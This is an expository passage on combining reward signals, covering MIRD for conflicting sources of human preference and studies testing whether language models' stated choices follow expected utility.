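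Products and minimums are more natural for the steps of a mathematical solution, where one mistake can ruin the result. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared the product, minimum, maximum and mean of the step scores. The maximum did badly, since one excellent step can't make up for an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers chose the minimum as their default because a single error invalidates a proof. A product also penalizes length. Twenty steps scored 0.95 each multiply to 0.36, while five steps scored 0.85 each multiply to 0.44. This penalty is correct if the scores are independent probabilities, but misleading if they are only rough marks.

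### Alice, the cake and the toast

Helpfulness and harmlessness are different things, so an answer can score well on one and badly on the other without either score being wrong. But two scores can also be conflicting estimates of the same thing. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from what she says infers that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices infers that she prefers cake, so at least one method is confidently wrong. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and keep giving in to temptation.

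The standard way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the likelihoods, but this can go badly wrong here. Suppose the first method gives likelihoods of 0.949 for toast, 0.05 for pasta and 0.001 for cake, and the second gives the same numbers with toast and cake swapped. Because each method gives the other's top choice a likelihood of only 0.001, the products are 0.00095 for both toast and cake, and 0.0025 for pasta. If the three foods were equally likely to begin with, pasta now has a probability of 57%, although both methods gave it a likelihood of only 0.05.

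Krasheninnikov and colleagues would rather have the machine become less certain. They want a range of possible reward functions, each with a probability, so that it can keep its options open and ask Alice questions. They propose four criteria for this range:

1. It should include every reward function that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other, since each source may be wrong about different features.
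2. It should include intermediate trade-offs. Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books cheap ones. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. If a dollar and an hour matter equally, the $2 flight is best, and if an hour matters twice as much, the $6 flight is. The machine should consider all four before asking her.
3. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the reward functions in the range should lead to it too. A robot shouldn't ask whether to use soap if both sources have it washing dishes with soap.
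4. The behaviours that the two sources recommend should come up about equally often.

Adding the two rewards can violate even the third criterion. Suppose one source gives up to 1 point for taste, the other gives up to 1 point for health, and neither scores nuts. Cake scores 1 for taste and 0 for health, toast scores 0 and 1, and a nut muffin scores 0.6 for each. Each source alone leads to a food without nuts, but their sum leads to the muffin, which totals 1.2 while cake and toast total 1 each.

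The researchers' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of rewards. It simulates agents that follow one source or the other, in random proportions, then uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that would explain all of this behaviour as a single agent's. Repeating the process produces a range of reward functions. The average behaviour under each one is a mixture of the behaviours that the two sources lead to, so with cake and toast it never includes the muffin. The researchers prove that following any of these rewards, with the same softmax planner, is at least as good for Alice as following the worse of the two sources.

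A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents whose reward takes some weights from each source. The table compares both versions with simple addition and with a bell curve centred on the average of the two rewards.

| Method | Any mix of feature weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Keeps behaviour both sources agree on | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | No | No | Only if they agree on everything | No |
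| Bell curve | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, feature by feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if every mix of weights also agrees | Yes |

No method meets every criterion in full, because the first and third conflict. The conflict appears in a toy kitchen where a robot can irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One source gave cake 3 points, the other gave toast 3 points, and both gave pasta 1. With MIRD, the robot made dough, because neither source's scores would ever lead it to make pasta. With MIRD-IF, it saved the flour, because both sources might be wrong about their favourites. Which robot behaved better depends on how much Alice's two sources can be trusted.

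In another test, one source gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. When the two rewards were added, the robot always made toast. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, it was the most likely to make dough and stop there, although it sometimes did nothing because the inferred reward for dough was negative.

The experiments all used a tiny world whose rules the robot knew, with rewards that were weighted sums of features. The researchers didn't test how well the methods help a machine choose its questions, and running inverse reinforcement learning for every sample could be too slow in a realistic setting. MIRD lets a robot do something useful before anyone knows whether Alice wants cake or toast, but it doesn't determine which she wants.

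### Do language models multiply probability by utility?

Language models also make choices when asked, and these choices may follow a rule that nobody deliberately trained into them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers repeated most questions ten times and presented the options in both orders.

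They then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming that it varies from one question to the next in a bell curve around an average. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should prefer the first about 84% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

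To test expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the list of outcomes. Suppose a model's choices imply a utility of 1.2 for $100 and −0.6 for $0. A lottery with a 50% chance of each should then have a utility of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.3. If the model's choices imply a utility of 0.5 for the lottery instead, the error is 0.2.

More capable models had a smaller average error, and this was also true when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, for example by comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. For these implicit lotteries, the correlation between a model's error and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68, so the score accounts for about 46% of the variation in the error. More capable models therefore come closer to expected utility, although the correlation doesn't measure how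 close.

The 50–50 lottery that Mazeika and colleagues give as an example is also a weak test of multiplication, because a model that ignored the probabilities and averaged the two utilities would get the same 0.3. Lopsided lotteries are much more informative. With a 90% chance of $100, expected utility is 1.02, while the plain average is still 0.3.

In another test, the researchers used 20 short scenarios in which a starting situation could lead to a good or a bad ending. The chance of the good ending was 70% from one start and 20% from another. In larger models, the value of a starting situation was closer to the sum of the values of its endings, each weighted by its chance. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic chances, such as hard work making promotion less likely, which suggests that the good fit wasn't automatic.

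Some models always chose "A", or always "B", when their preferences were weak. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because averaging over both orders of the options made the utilities fit better. But averaging would also cancel out a meaningless habit of choosing the first letter. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an indifferent model should give each label half the probability rather than always choosing "A".

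The main criticism, made in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), is that these are stated preferences. That paper instead studies models' choices between real tasks. It also cites a 2026 study that compared stated and revealed preferences and found only moderate coherence. In another study it cites, by Buchanan and Foster, every model avoided risk in economic decisions, which expected utility allows, but to very different degrees.

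In the original study, the largest models' answers to open-ended questions matched the highest-utility option just over 60% of the time, so the utilities left many choices unexplained. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the pairwise questions with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, so these newer models also rank outcomes consistently. However, the paper's title describes a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. The 94% figure also covers choices between outcomes, not lotteries, and a model could rank outcomes consistently whether its values add or multiply.

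*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) examines language models using four axioms that together imply expected utility. One of them, independence, requires that a preference between two lotteries depend only on how they differ. In the first section's example, cutting the chances on both tickets to a tenth only adds the same 90% chance of nothing to each. A model that satisfies independence therefore can't switch tickets, though someone who adds may.
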